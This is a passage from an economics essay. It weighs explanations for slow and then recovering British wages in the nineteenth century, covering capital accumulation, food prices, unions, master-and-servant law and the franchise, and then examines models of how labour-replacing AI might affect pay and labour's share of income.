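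Slow productivity growth explains why pay rose slowly, but not why it rose more slowly than output. For that to happen, labour's share of income had to fall or relative prices had to change. Crafts's account and the food-price account therefore fit together well. Slow productivity growth limited the product wage, and expensive food or cheap exports reduced what that wage could buy.

### What remains if labour's share held steady

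If Crafts's labour shares are right, there is much less for Allen's model to explain. The newer output figures also show no sign of the technological surge that, in the model, began in 1800 and made capital scarce. Output per worker grew more slowly between 1800 and 1830, at 0.31 per cent a year, than in the three decades before, at 0.43 per cent. Growth sped up only after 1830, to 0.92 per cent a year, and the consumption wage then grew slightly faster than output per worker.

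Profits did rise, but mostly before factories and steam had spread far. In Crafts's figures, the profit rate rose from 9.8 per cent in 1770 to 15.3 per cent in 1800, fell to 14.1 per cent in 1830 and reached 16.9 per cent in 1860. Something like Allen's mechanism might explain the fall in labour's share in the late eighteenth century, although productivity was growing slowly then.

The low elasticity also depends on which income shares are used. Capital's income relative to labour's rose 3.8-fold between 1770 and 1860 in the shares Allen used to fit his model, but not quite twofold in Crafts's. If *K* ÷ *AL* fell by the same amount in both cases, using Crafts's shares in the simple formula raises the elasticity from 0.2 to about 0.35 to 0.4. Capital and labour would still be hard to substitute for each other, but a shortage of capital would reduce wages much less.

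Crafts's estimates of income shares also weaken the link between profits and investment. Allen and Crafts start from the same division of income in 1800, which implies, at Allen's savings rates, that owners saved 7.6 per cent of national income. By 1860 Allen's shares raise this to 10.4 per cent, close to the actual investment rate of about 10 per cent in the 1850s. Crafts's shares give only about 7 per cent, because profits grew mainly at the expense of rents, and landlords had been saving too. To fund the actual investment, owners must then have saved a growing fraction of their incomes for some other reason. This casts doubt on Allen's conclusion that income had to shift to property owners for industrialisation to go ahead.

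The model's general logic still holds, whatever happened in Britain. When capital and labour cannot easily replace each other, workers gain if capital keeps up with technology and lose if it falls behind. In Britain, population growth, slow productivity growth and relative prices together explain the slow rise in living standards better than a large transfer from workers to capitalists does. The evidence is too imprecise to show how much each factor contributed.

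Allen's model also contains no bargaining, law or politics. Pay always equals what one more worker would add to output, so neither employers nor unions can change it. The model therefore leaves out agreements like the one among Manchester cotton masters not to hire each other's discontented spinners. If such agreements held wages down, the extra money would appear as profit in Allen's data, because he calculated profit as a remainder, and anyone using the model would attribute it to a shortage of capital.

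## What helped wages catch up after about 1840?

In Allen's model, investment ended the pause in wage growth, but the catch-up in capital does not explain why wages then grew faster than output. Other writers credit new kinds of work, trade unions, the vote, schools or cheap American wheat. Some of these came too late to have started the recovery. Acemoglu and Johnson, who are fairly pessimistic about the earlier decades, report wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s, before most of the reforms that might have helped workers.

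### Two stages of recovery

According to Allen, the real wage grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, more slowly than output per worker, which grew by 1.12 per cent. Between 1860 and 1900, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, by 1.61 per cent a year compared with 1.03 per cent. Over those 40 years the real wage rose by 89 per cent and output per worker by 51 per cent, so by 1900 pay was about 26 per cent higher than if it had only kept pace with output since 1860 (1.894 ÷ 1.507 ≈ 1.26).

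Anything that started the recovery must have been in place by the 1830s, but a later change could still have contributed to the extra 26 per cent.

| Year | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| 1824–25 | Parliament legalises trade unions but restricts strikes |
| 1832 | First Reform Act gives the vote to more of the middle class |
| 1833 | Factory Act limits child labour in textile mills and creates inspectors |
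| 1846 | Parliament repeals the Corn Laws |
| 1847 | Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills |
| 1867 | Second Reform Act gives the vote to many urban workers |
| 1870 | Education Act commits the government to schooling for all |
| 1871 | Trade Union Act gives unions a secure legal status |
| 1875 | Peaceful picketing becomes legal, and leaving a job early stops being a crime |
| 1884 | Third Reform Act extends the vote to many rural workers |

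Faster growth may be the main reason workers began to do better in the first stage, if Crafts's figures are right. He estimates that output per worker grew about three times as fast after 1830 as before, and that pay kept up with it.

### New kinds of work

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. Railways needed engine drivers, signalmen, clerks to handle tickets and freight, and people to build and repair locomotives. Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks like these played little part in industrialisation before the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. They also stress methods from the United States, where manufacturers standardised parts and processes so that less skilled workers could produce more. As these methods spread through Europe, factories hired more people for design, maintenance and office work.

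The timing of new tasks fits both stages of the recovery, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model such tasks raise both pay and labour's share of income. But it is harder to say how much they added. Acemoglu and Johnson do not estimate how many people did this work or how much it contributed to average wages, and labour's share reflects only the net effect of work lost to machines and work gained by people. In Crafts's figures that share was 59 per cent in 1840 and slightly higher in 1860, so if machines were taking over tasks in those decades, something was creating roughly as much work for people.

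That work did not have to be of a new kind. Thousands of men built the railways with picks, shovels and wheelbarrows, much as canal diggers had worked before them. Rising incomes also created demand for more builders, shopkeepers and servants. But the gains seem to have come from outside cotton, the industry that mechanised first. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages rose little even for cotton factory workers between about 1820 and 1850.

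### Cheap food

Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, too late to have started the recovery. Repeal did not make bread much cheaper at first, either. Wheat cost only slightly less in the 1850s and 1860s than in the last years of the Corn Laws, because carrying grain long distances was still expensive. Then railways and steamships connected the American prairies to British ports, and the British price of wheat roughly halved between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s.

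A fall in the relative price of food could explain why the consumption wage outgrew output in the second stage. If a family spends half its income on food, and food becomes a third cheaper relative to everything else, the same pay buys 20 per cent more, because the family's old shopping now costs five-sixths as much. A change of that size would account for most of the extra 26 per cent.

Allen, however, concludes that cheap American food was not the decisive reason real wages rose after 1870, because his model tracks wages reasonably well after 1860 without including grain imports. But his model has only one good, so it cannot test the effect of cheap food, just as it cannot test the effect of the Corn Laws.

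Estimates of labour's share of income suggest that food mattered more than Allen allows. If relative prices had not changed, pay could have outgrown output by 26 per cent only if labour's share had also risen by 26 per cent. Starting from Allen's estimate for 1860, the share would have risen from 44 to 56 per cent, his figure for 1800. Starting from Crafts's estimate, it would have risen from 60 to 76 per cent, far above any estimate for the nineteenth century. So if Crafts is right that labour's share never fell much, most of the extra gain after 1860 must have come from cheaper food and other consumer goods.

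Even Allen's version of the recovery may partly reflect changes in prices. He calculated labour's share from the consumption wage, so cheaper bread would raise that share in his figures.

Some of this gain came out of landowners' incomes. Land rents in Britain had risen slowly for a century, but they levelled off and then slumped as grain imports grew. The effect on farm workers was mixed, because their food became cheaper but their employers' crops lost value.

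### Emigration

Millions of people left Britain for North America and Australasia during the nineteenth century. Emigration can raise pay at home because fewer workers share the available land and capital, but the effect was probably modest. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that in 1860 a workforce 10 per cent larger would have lowered real wages by about 4 per cent. If emigration left the workforce of 1900 a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been, it raised pay by about 4 per cent, or roughly a sixth of the extra gain.

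British savers also invested heavily overseas in this period, in Argentine railways for example. This left less money for factories in Britain, which may have cancelled part of the benefit. Emigration did not make workers scarcer, because Britain's population kept growing as fast as before.

### The right to combine

Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, workers who joined together to demand higher pay or shorter hours could go to prison. It was also illegal for employers to combine, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the government did not enforce that ban. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824. After a wave of strikes, it passed a stricter law in 1825 that let workers bargain together over wages and hours but punished vaguely defined offences such as "molestation" and "obstruction".

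An employer can easily replace one worker who asks for more money, but would find it much harder to replace a whole workforce that strikes. Still, there is little sign that repeal of the Combination Acts helped start the recovery, though it came early enough that it could have. In Crafts's figures, the product wage rose faster than output per worker between 1800 and 1830, although the Acts were in force for most of that time. Handloom weavers' pay kept falling after repeal, because a strike is a weak threat when the employer can buy cloth from somebody else.

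Unions became much stronger after 1871, when Parliament protected their funds and ruled that they were not illegal merely because they restrained trade. By 1892 they had about 1.6 million members, roughly one worker in ten. If union members earned 15 per cent more than they otherwise would have, and nobody else's pay changed, unions raised average pay by 1.5 per cent. The true effect may have been larger, since some employers probably paid more to keep unions out, or smaller, if high union rates pushed other workers into crowded trades. Either way, unions with so few members are unlikely to account for an extra 26 per cent in everybody's pay.

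### Prison for leaving a job

Until 1875, under master and servant law, a British worker who left before the end of a contract could face criminal prosecution, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil claim. The historian Christopher Frank describes a long campaign against these penalties by trade unions, a few radical solicitors and the Chartists, a working-class movement for the vote. He finds that employers in many regions used the threat of prison to discipline workers and defeat industrial action. A strike without proper notice was usually a breach of contract, so employers could still prosecute strikers after the repeal of the Combination Acts.

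The best evidence on how this law affected pay comes from *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013). In its model, a worker agrees to a steady wage for a fixed period. If business improves during that period, other employers offer more and the worker is tempted to leave, but the employer can prevent this by prosecuting. The model therefore predicts more prosecutions when business is good.

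Naidu and Yuchtman tested this using changes in the prices of local industries' products, which individual employers and workers could not control. When demand for textiles, iron or coal rose, prosecutions rose too. That would be surprising if employers had used the law mainly against lazy or unreliable workers.

After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had previously had more prosecutions. Wages in those counties also began to respond more strongly to changes in labour demand. Both results suggest that the threat of prison had kept some workers from taking better-paid jobs.

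The rise in wages was not all gain, however. Suppose a miner earned a steady 20 shillings a week under the old law. Without it, he might earn 24 shillings a week in a good year and 18 in a bad one. His average would rise to 21 shillings, but he would have to get through the bad years on less than before. Some workers may have valued the security they lost.

Comparing counties also cannot show how much abolition raised pay nationally, because the comparison leaves out any rise that was the same in every county, such as one caused by workers everywhere bargaining more freely. And the reform came in 1875, about four decades too late to start the recovery. Still, the study is good evidence that pay depended on workers' legal position as well as on technology.

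### The vote

Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The Reform Act of that year raised the electorate to 813,000 but left out some 23 million people, including almost the whole working class. In 1867 the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and workers became the majority in every urban constituency. The Act of 1884 doubled the electorate again.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the ruling elite gave the vote to people who might tax it in order to prevent revolution. The elite could have offered higher wages or poor relief instead, but the vote was harder to take back, and workers had reason to doubt that other concessions would last once the danger had passed.

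In a simplified version of their model, a poor family has an income of 60 a year. The highest tax that the rich cannot avoid would raise this to 68. A revolution would redistribute wealth but destroy some of it in the fighting, leaving the family with 65 a year permanently. If the poor have the vote, they can set the tax themselves and receive 68 every year, so they have no reason to revolt.

Suppose the elite keeps power and pays the extra 8 only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is half of all years, the family averages 64, which is worse than revolution, so the elite has to concede the vote. If a revolt is possible in three years out of four, the family averages 66 and can accept the elite's promises. So a working class that is always ready to revolt may be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist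 party in Europe, created a welfare state long before it became a democracy.

Acemoglu and Robinson's historical evidence for Britain is fairly good. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, told Parliament that its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". An economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park preceded the second reform, in 1867. Some historians instead credit party rivalry, since the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed the 1867 Act after opposing a milder Liberal proposal. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives lost the next election.

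The Chartists are harder to explain with the theory. They presented mass petitions for the vote in 1839, 1842 and 1848, the second with more than three million signatures, and Parliament rejected all of them. If fear of revolt was decisive, the 1840s would seem a more likely time for reform than 1867. The government may have been confident that it could contain the Chartists by force.

Extending the vote did little to raise wages through taxes and benefits. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, but national health insurance, unemployment insurance and state pensions were introduced between 1906 and 1914, decades after wages began to catch up. Benefits are also not counted as wages, so they cannot explain a rise in measured pay.

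Acemoglu and Robinson also cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero, when everyone has the same income, to one, when one person has all the income. In these estimates, it rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 in 1901. The turning point fits the date of reform well, but the coefficient had already fallen to 0.55 by 1881, when the government still redistributed very little. Other historians have also questioned the underlying data.

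The vote could have affected pay more directly through labour law. The Second Reform Act of 1867 made workers the majority of voters in the towns, which gave both parties reason to court them. Parliament then passed the union laws of 1871 and 1875, and by 1875 it had also abolished prison for breach of contract. If Naidu and Yuchtman are right about the effects of ending that penalty, the 1867 reform probably raised some workers' pay, though not until the recovery in wages was well under way.

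### Factory Acts and schools

The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older children. By removing some cheap labour, such laws could have raised the pay of adults who competed with children for work. But the early Acts were too narrow to have started a national rise in wages, because they covered little outside textiles until Parliament extended them to most other factories in the 1860s.

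The Acts mattered more for hours, so the gains from factory reform appear poorly, if at all, in the wage figures. If a woman's working week fell from 69 hours to 60 and she still earned 10 shillings, her hourly pay rose by 15 per cent, but a series of weekly wages would show no change. If employers cut her weekly pay to match the shorter hours, the series would show a loss, though she might still have preferred the extra free time. Families who had relied on children's earnings also lost income at first.

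Schooling expanded later still. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, 40 per cent of ten-year-olds attended school in 1870 and all did by 1900. A ten-year-old in 1870 was only 20 in 1880, so the new schools could hardly have changed the average worker's skills before the last years of the century. Allen finds little increase in literacy or schooling before 1860, and no sign that better-educated workers' pay was rising faster than other workers' pay, as it should have if employers had badly needed them.

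The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in 2006 that this need grew as industry developed. Early factories mainly needed machines and buildings. Later ones needed workers who could read instructions, keep records and look after complicated equipment, so owners could earn more from their capital if the state educated the workforce. Galor and Moav therefore argued that capitalists supported public schooling out of self-interest. They found that members of Parliament from areas with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902. However, that vote came after wages had caught up, so it is weaker evidence of why Parliament acted in 1870.

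Becker, Hornung and Woessmann, in *Catch Me If You Can*, offer some support from Prussia, the largest German state. They linked school enrolment in 334 counties in 1816 to factory employment in 1849 and 1882. Because the school figures predate industrialisation, they help separate the effect of education on industry from the reverse. Counties with better schooling industrialised more outside textiles, whereas earlier research, mostly on British textiles, had found that formal education mattered little. Schooling may therefore have become more useful in Britain as engineering and other industries overtook cotton, but at most it contributed to the second stage of the recovery.

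### Investment or power?

Allen credits the rise in living standards after 1850 mainly to productivity growth and capital accumulation. Acemoglu and Johnson think technology was necessary but not enough. They think new technologies had to create work for people, and workers also needed enough power, through unions and the vote, to claim a share of what they produced.

The timing supports Allen on one important point, that workers evidently did not need much formal power for their pay to start rising. Average wages rose for about 30 years while few workers could vote, unions had little legal protection and employers could have workers jailed for leaving. Competition between employers can raise wages even when workers are not organised, and employers have more reason to compete when the economy is growing and there is plenty of new investment.

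In Allen's figures, the rate of profit stayed roughly level from the middle of the century until the First World War. It should have fallen after 1870 if unions and voters had won higher wages at employers' expense. Landowners lost more clearly, mainly because of imported grain. But land received only about a tenth of income in 1860, too little to supply the whole rise in labour's share that Allen reports. Either workers took something from capital or, as seems more likely, part of that rise reflects cheaper food.

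Acemoglu and Johnson have better evidence on what happened to individual workers. Allen's model doesn't include employers who keep wages down by threatening people with prison. It also can't explain why factories stopped employing very young children or why working hours fell. Power probably affected the terms on which people worked more than it affected the national average wage.

Power is also difficult to separate from technology, because workers may gain rights when employers need their cooperation. Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024) make this argument about the end of serfdom in Prussia. Landlords could force serfs to dig a field and see whether they had done it, but careful industrial work was much harder to supervise. Owners of industrial capital therefore had a reason to free workers and pay them for their effort. Counties where the elite initially owned more industrial capital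 freed their serfs faster. If something similar happened in Britain, some of the reforms that strengthened workers resulted from demand for their labour.

### The Prussian comparison

Prussia is a useful check because it industrialised later than Britain and under a much less democratic government. In *Industrialization and the Return to Labor*, Becker and Hornung (2025) collected unskilled workers' wages in 667 Prussian towns and villages between 1800 and 1879, and extended the series to 1914 with county-level figures. They compared places near coal, which industry needed for steam power and iron, with places farther away. Wages in coal-rich regions pulled ahead once industrialisation accelerated in the 1850s, and the gap kept growing until the First World War.

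Those gains began while Prussia's voting system gave most of the influence to those who paid the most tax, and before workers gained a general right to form unions in 1869. Like the British timing, the Prussian evidence indicates that industrial growth could raise even unskilled workers' pay before they had much political power.

The Prussian comparison also gives little support to the idea that a long pause in wage growth must come first. Prussia adopted railways and heavy industry early in its industrialisation, while Britain had spent decades mechanising cotton before it built railways. That difference fits both Acemoglu and Johnson's emphasis on technologies that create new work and Crafts's view that British wages grew slowly because early productivity growth was slow. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. Because it compares coal regions with other regions, it also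 doesn't show whether pay kept up with output in Prussia as a whole.

Higher wages did not make Germany more equal, either. Acemoglu and Robinson cite figures showing that the richest 5 per cent received 28 per cent of income in the 1870s and 32 per cent in the 1890s. Their share fell slightly before the First World War, but the large fall came in the 1920s, after Germany had become a democracy and greatly increased redistributive spending.

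## Would wages recover in the same way if AI can replace most labour?

In nineteenth-century Britain, new mills, mines and railways needed people to run them, so investment eventually raised pay. AI could break that link, because building more data centres does not make office workers scarce if a data centre can do an office's work with hardly any staff. In Allen's model, wages recovered as capital grew. In an economy with such AI, more capital might not raise wages, or might raise them while labour's share of income collapsed.

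### A smaller share of a larger total

The wage recovery in Allen's model depends on a low elasticity of substitution, σ, between capital and labour. In the simple version of the model, capital's income relative to labour's is proportional to (*K* ÷ *AL*)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ), where *K* is capital and *AL* is effective labour. If σ is 2 instead of 0.2, the exponent is 0.5 instead of −4, so doubling capital per unit of effective labour raises capital's relative income by about 41 per cent (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41).

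Pay still rises, because output grows by more than labour's share shrinks. The table assumes an initial labour share of 70 per cent, a σ of 2 and an unchanged workforce.

| Capital | Output | Average pay | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.26 | × 1.12 | 62% |
| × 10 | × 2.7 | × 1.65 | 42% |
| × 100 | × 13.7 | × 3.7 | 19% |

In the last row, workers have suffered an enormous relative loss but are almost four times as well off as before. If capital and labour are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output, more capital cannot lower pay at any value of σ. Each new machine earns what it adds to output, and it either lowers the return on existing machines or leaves it unchanged. Any income the owners of existing machines lose goes to workers.

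Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that labour's share of income means little unless we also know how fast the economy is growing. If the share halved over 20 years, total pay would hold steady with growth of 3.5 per cent a year and rise with faster growth.

### When pay itself falls

For more AI to lower average pay, people and AI usually have to compete for something else that is scarce. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, includes such competition by separating AI from other capital, such as buildings and vehicles:

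*Y* = *K*^α × [*L*^ρ + *M*^ρ]^((1 − α) ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here *M* is the effective amount of AI, *K* is now only the other capital, α is that capital's share of income, and σ measures how readily AI replaces labour. Let *s* be AI's share of what AI and labour earn together. Suppose the amount of AI rises by 1 per cent while *K* and *L* stay the same:

- Output rises by (1 − α)*s* per cent, because (1 − α)*s* is AI's share of all income.
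- Labour's share of income changes by −ρ*s* per cent.
- Pay is labour's share times output per worker, so it changes by (1 − α − ρ)*s* per cent.

Labour's share therefore falls whenever ρ is above zero, which means σ is above 1. Pay falls only if ρ is above 1 − α, which means σ is above 1 ÷ α. If other capital receives a third of income, pay falls only if σ is above 3. When σ is between 1 and 3, more AI raises pay but reduces labour's share of income.

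Yango sets σ at 2 and *s* at about 0.21. Ten per cent more AI then raises output by 1.4 per cent and pay by 0.35 per cent, while labour's share falls from 53 to about 52.5 per cent. With σ at 5 and the same initial shares, the same increase in AI would lower pay by about 0.3 per cent. Yango's choice of 2 for σ is a cautious guess. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in general lie between 0.4 and 0.7, with some as high as 1.3, but Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce.

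The second threshold also depends on other capital staying fixed. If AI can drive lorries and nobody buys more lorries, human and AI drivers compete for the same vehicles. But if owners add enough other capital to keep its return constant, pay in Yango's formula rises at any finite σ, and stays the same if AI and people are perfect substitutes. The problem Allen described, capital failing to keep up, can therefore recur with AI. In Yango's full simulation, savers at first move money out of other capital and into AI, though pay still rises very slightly.

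### Capital that no longer needs workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would push labour's share of income towards zero. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose.

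They expect this correction to stop working once machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Robots would remain useful as their numbers grew, because they would not need human workers. Income from capital could then grow without limit and far exceed income from work.

Trammell and Patel think governments or companies could delay this, but not prevent it, by developing technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. If wages keep rising, a machine that costs more than a worker today will eventually cost less.

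Their prediction is about shares of income, and they accept that wages might be very high in absolute terms. But the relative loss would be severe, because wealth is much less equally distributed than income. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the public company shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Young people would find it harder to catch up with their elders by saving from wages, and poor countries could no longer grow quickly by combining imported machines with cheap labour.

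### A ceiling on pay

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what people would earn in such an economy. It assumes that computers can do any valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it does not. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and live performance, can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back.

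In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, and people who still do that work earn what it would cost to replace them with compute. Suppose it costs $30 to rent the compute that would do an hour of an engineer's work. The engineer then earns $30 an hour, and still earns about $30 if national output grows a hundredfold. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

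Pay therefore stays positive but stops growing, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so everyone alive together performs at most about 10^28. The world's computers might one day perform 10^54.

Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay cannot fall below its level before AI. He imagines workers moving to a zone without AI and producing exactly what they used to. Since they could do this, a competitive economy must pay them at least as much to stay. This holds for workers as a group, so people with particular skills can still lose heavily.

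How suddenly workers lose pay depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total pay rises steadily, although wages in each trade may fall for a time. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work at once. Workers whose other tasks have already been automated then lose the extra pay their rare skill had earned them.

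### When machine workers need equipment too

Restrepo's guarantee holds if skill and compute are the only scarce inputs. But people in an AI-free zone would also need tractors and buildings, and would have to match the price AI firms were willing to pay for them.

Suppose each worker uses $100,000 of equipment, equipment earns a third of income, and production follows the Cobb-Douglas formula. A new kind of machine can do anything a worker can, but needs the same equipment. Owners divide their capital between equipment and these machine workers so that both earn the same return.

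| Cost of one machine worker | Effect on average pay |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | −37% |
| $100,000 | −21% |
| $200,000 | 0 |
| $400,000 | up to +26%, as capital grows |

In the first row, owners shift half of their capital into machine workers, one for each person. Output rises by 26 per cent, but each worker, human or machine, has a quarter as much equipment as before, and people's pay falls by 37 per cent. More investment raises output further but not pay, because owners add machine workers and equipment in the same proportion. In Allen's model, by contrast, investment eventually gave each worker more equipment.

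Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled when such a fall could happen in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, machines take over people's tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Automation crowds people into the remaining tasks, while investment increases the demand for those tasks. If automation is slow enough and people can always do something more complex, pay can rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, pay collapses. Pay can start to fall before then if automation is faster than investment.

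Predicting how far pay would fall is much harder than predicting whether it could fall. As the table shows, the size of the fall depends on what a machine worker costs compared with ordinary equipment, and we cannot learn that from past data.

### Building AI or competing with it

An average can hide very different outcomes among workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. AI can replace some workers, such as customer service staff and translators. Others, such as machine learning engineers, help to build AI but could also work elsewhere. A third group, including nurses and managers, use AI in their work but neither build it nor compete with it. The workers whom AI can replace also supply some of the labour used to make it, perhaps by testing systems or preparing data.

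Suppose the groups are equal in size, each begins with a third of all income, and AI firms spend equally on engineers and replaceable workers. Once AI is productive enough to be worth using, a further 73 per cent rise in its productivity lets it take over all the replaceable workers' jobs outside the AI industry. The model's equations imply that pay then changes as follows.

| Workers | Change in pay |
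|---|---|
| Those AI can replace | −45% |
| Those who only use AI | +10% |
| Those who build AI | +65% |

Output and average pay both rise by 10 per cent. Replaceable workers earn less because they cannot charge more than AI costs for the same work. Engineers earn more because AI firms and other employers compete to hire them. The gap between the two wages depends only on how productive AI is, so reducing the number of replaceable workers would not narrow it.

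The equations also imply that replaceable workers' pay grows again after this point. These workers now all help to make AI, and their pay rises in step with output. In this example, their pay returns to its original level once output is twice its original level.

That recovery depends on the assumption that AI production will always need people and pay them a fixed share of its revenue. If AI learns to build AI, wages may not recover. The model also has no capital, so workers as a group receive all income unless an AI monopoly takes some as profit. The model is good for showing how AI could divide workers, but it cannot show whether owners would gain at workers' expense.

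### An estimate from American data

The most data-driven of these models gives the smallest effects. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89 between AI hardware and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment in the United States. Since this is below one, AI and the bundle complement each other slightly more than they replace each other.

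Luduvice and Pinheiro then simulate two permanent changes. In one, the price of AI hardware halves. In the other, the weight of AI in the production formula doubles, as it might if managers insisted on using AI for more tasks. The table shows the long-run effects on output and on each group's consumption.

| | Output | Low-skilled workers | High-skilled workers | Business owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
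| AI costs half as much | +1.0% | +0.4% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| AI's weight doubles | −1.9% | −0.7% | −5.0% | −0.3% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | −1.7% | +1.1% |

Consumption also depends on taxes, transfers and income from capital, so these figures don't measure wage changes. But relative wages move in the same direction. High-skilled workers initially earn 1.82 times as much as low-skilled workers. The ratio rises to 1.85 when AI becomes cheaper and falls to 1.73 when AI's weight doubles.

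Output falls in the second experiment because the economy comes to depend on a scarce input. A firm free to keep its old methods would presumably not make such a change, so this result is more a warning about forced adoption than a forecast.

The estimate of 0.89 is useful evidence about the recent past but has serious limits as a guide to the future. Luduvice and Pinheiro measure AI as hardware and fill in some of the missing data with investment in computers and related equipment. In the version of their model they estimate, AI combines directly only with skilled labour and equipment, so it cannot take over low-skilled work task by task. AI also accounts for only about 2.4 per cent of the income of the bundle it belongs to, which largely explains why even halving its price has so little effect.

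### Do past elasticities tell us about AI?

Brian Albrecht, the economist who replied to the fictional collapse scenario, also replied to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He points out that most measured elasticities of substitution between capital and labour are well below one. Trammell and Patel agree, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, but they expect the elasticity to rise as the technology changes. Firms in those studies mostly chose among machines that needed people to operate them, so the estimates cannot rule out a high elasticity for machines that don't. Albrecht also finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easier.

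Albrecht's stronger objection is that capital's share could stop rising at 60 or 80 per cent instead of reaching 100. As long as people and machines are not perfect substitutes, labour's share goes to zero only if capital grows without limit. That requires the return on new capital to always be high enough to make people save and to cover the falling value of old equipment. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year, mainly because better models replace it. If savers also want 3 per cent for waiting, each machine has to earn 33 per cent of its value a year.

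This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will fall to zero, but it has done little to slow AI investment so far. New hardware offers more computing power for the money, which makes old hardware lose value quickly but also means the same savings buy more. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that quality-adjusted AI prices fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024. The American stock of AI capital, measured the same way, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024.

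In Restrepo's model, labour can keep some value even when machines are perfect substitutes for it. If a machine costs $30 an hour to run, a person who can do the same work is still worth about $30 an hour. Albrecht's further claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless therefore does not follow.

Optimists can also point to the history of computing, though it is a better guide to AI that assists workers than to AI that can replace nearly all of them. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 per cent of GDP, despite 50 years of rapid improvement. Computing power became so cheap that businesses could buy vastly more of it without using much of the economy's income. But people still had to decide what to do with the computers and do most other work.

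### Work that people want people to do

The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's summary, *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he argues that people will still prefer human-made content and human connection even if AI can do every job. Reece (2026) also quotes him as saying that people have continually created jobs that nobody could have imagined beforehand. He hopes that publications like his newsletter can bring communities together, but admits that this might be wishful thinking.

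If AI can replace most labour, labour's share of national income depends on how people spend their money as they get richer. Suppose they always spend a fifth of their income on things that only other people can provide, such as live music. Workers then receive about a fifth of national income however many robots there are, and their pay grows as fast as output. If this spending instead falls from 20 per cent of income to 1 per cent while output grows a hundredfold, labour's share falls to about 1 per cent, but people in these jobs together earn five times as much as before.

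Restrepo suspects that machines could provide the human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as skilled as the world's best, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also suggests that few parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because a machine provided it. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport or live music. Much of their appeal may be that people are performing, and AI can't provide that however much compute it has.

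The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* observes that before industrialisation it was hard to separate a product from its maker, such as a shirt from its weaver. Once factories separated the two, most buyers chose the cheaper cloth, and cotton handloom weaving almost disappeared. A preference for human work will not protect many jobs if people give it up when the machine-made version is much cheaper.

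Optimists and pessimists about labour's share differ most clearly on whether people will keep spending a substantial part of their growing incomes on work that machines cannot closely imitate. If people do, human labour stays scarce and its pay can keep up with growth. Trammell and Patel assume that people won't. They accept that some human jobs may survive, but expect machines to offer good enough alternatives that spending does not shift strongly towards the human version.

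### Land and energy

Even if people and machines had all the equipment they needed, they might still compete for land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources, not counting the value of urban land. Suppose this share stays the same, machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, and everything except natural resources, including the combined workforce of people and machines, grows tenfold. Pay would then fall by about 11 per cent, or by about 29 per cent if the growth were a thousandfold.

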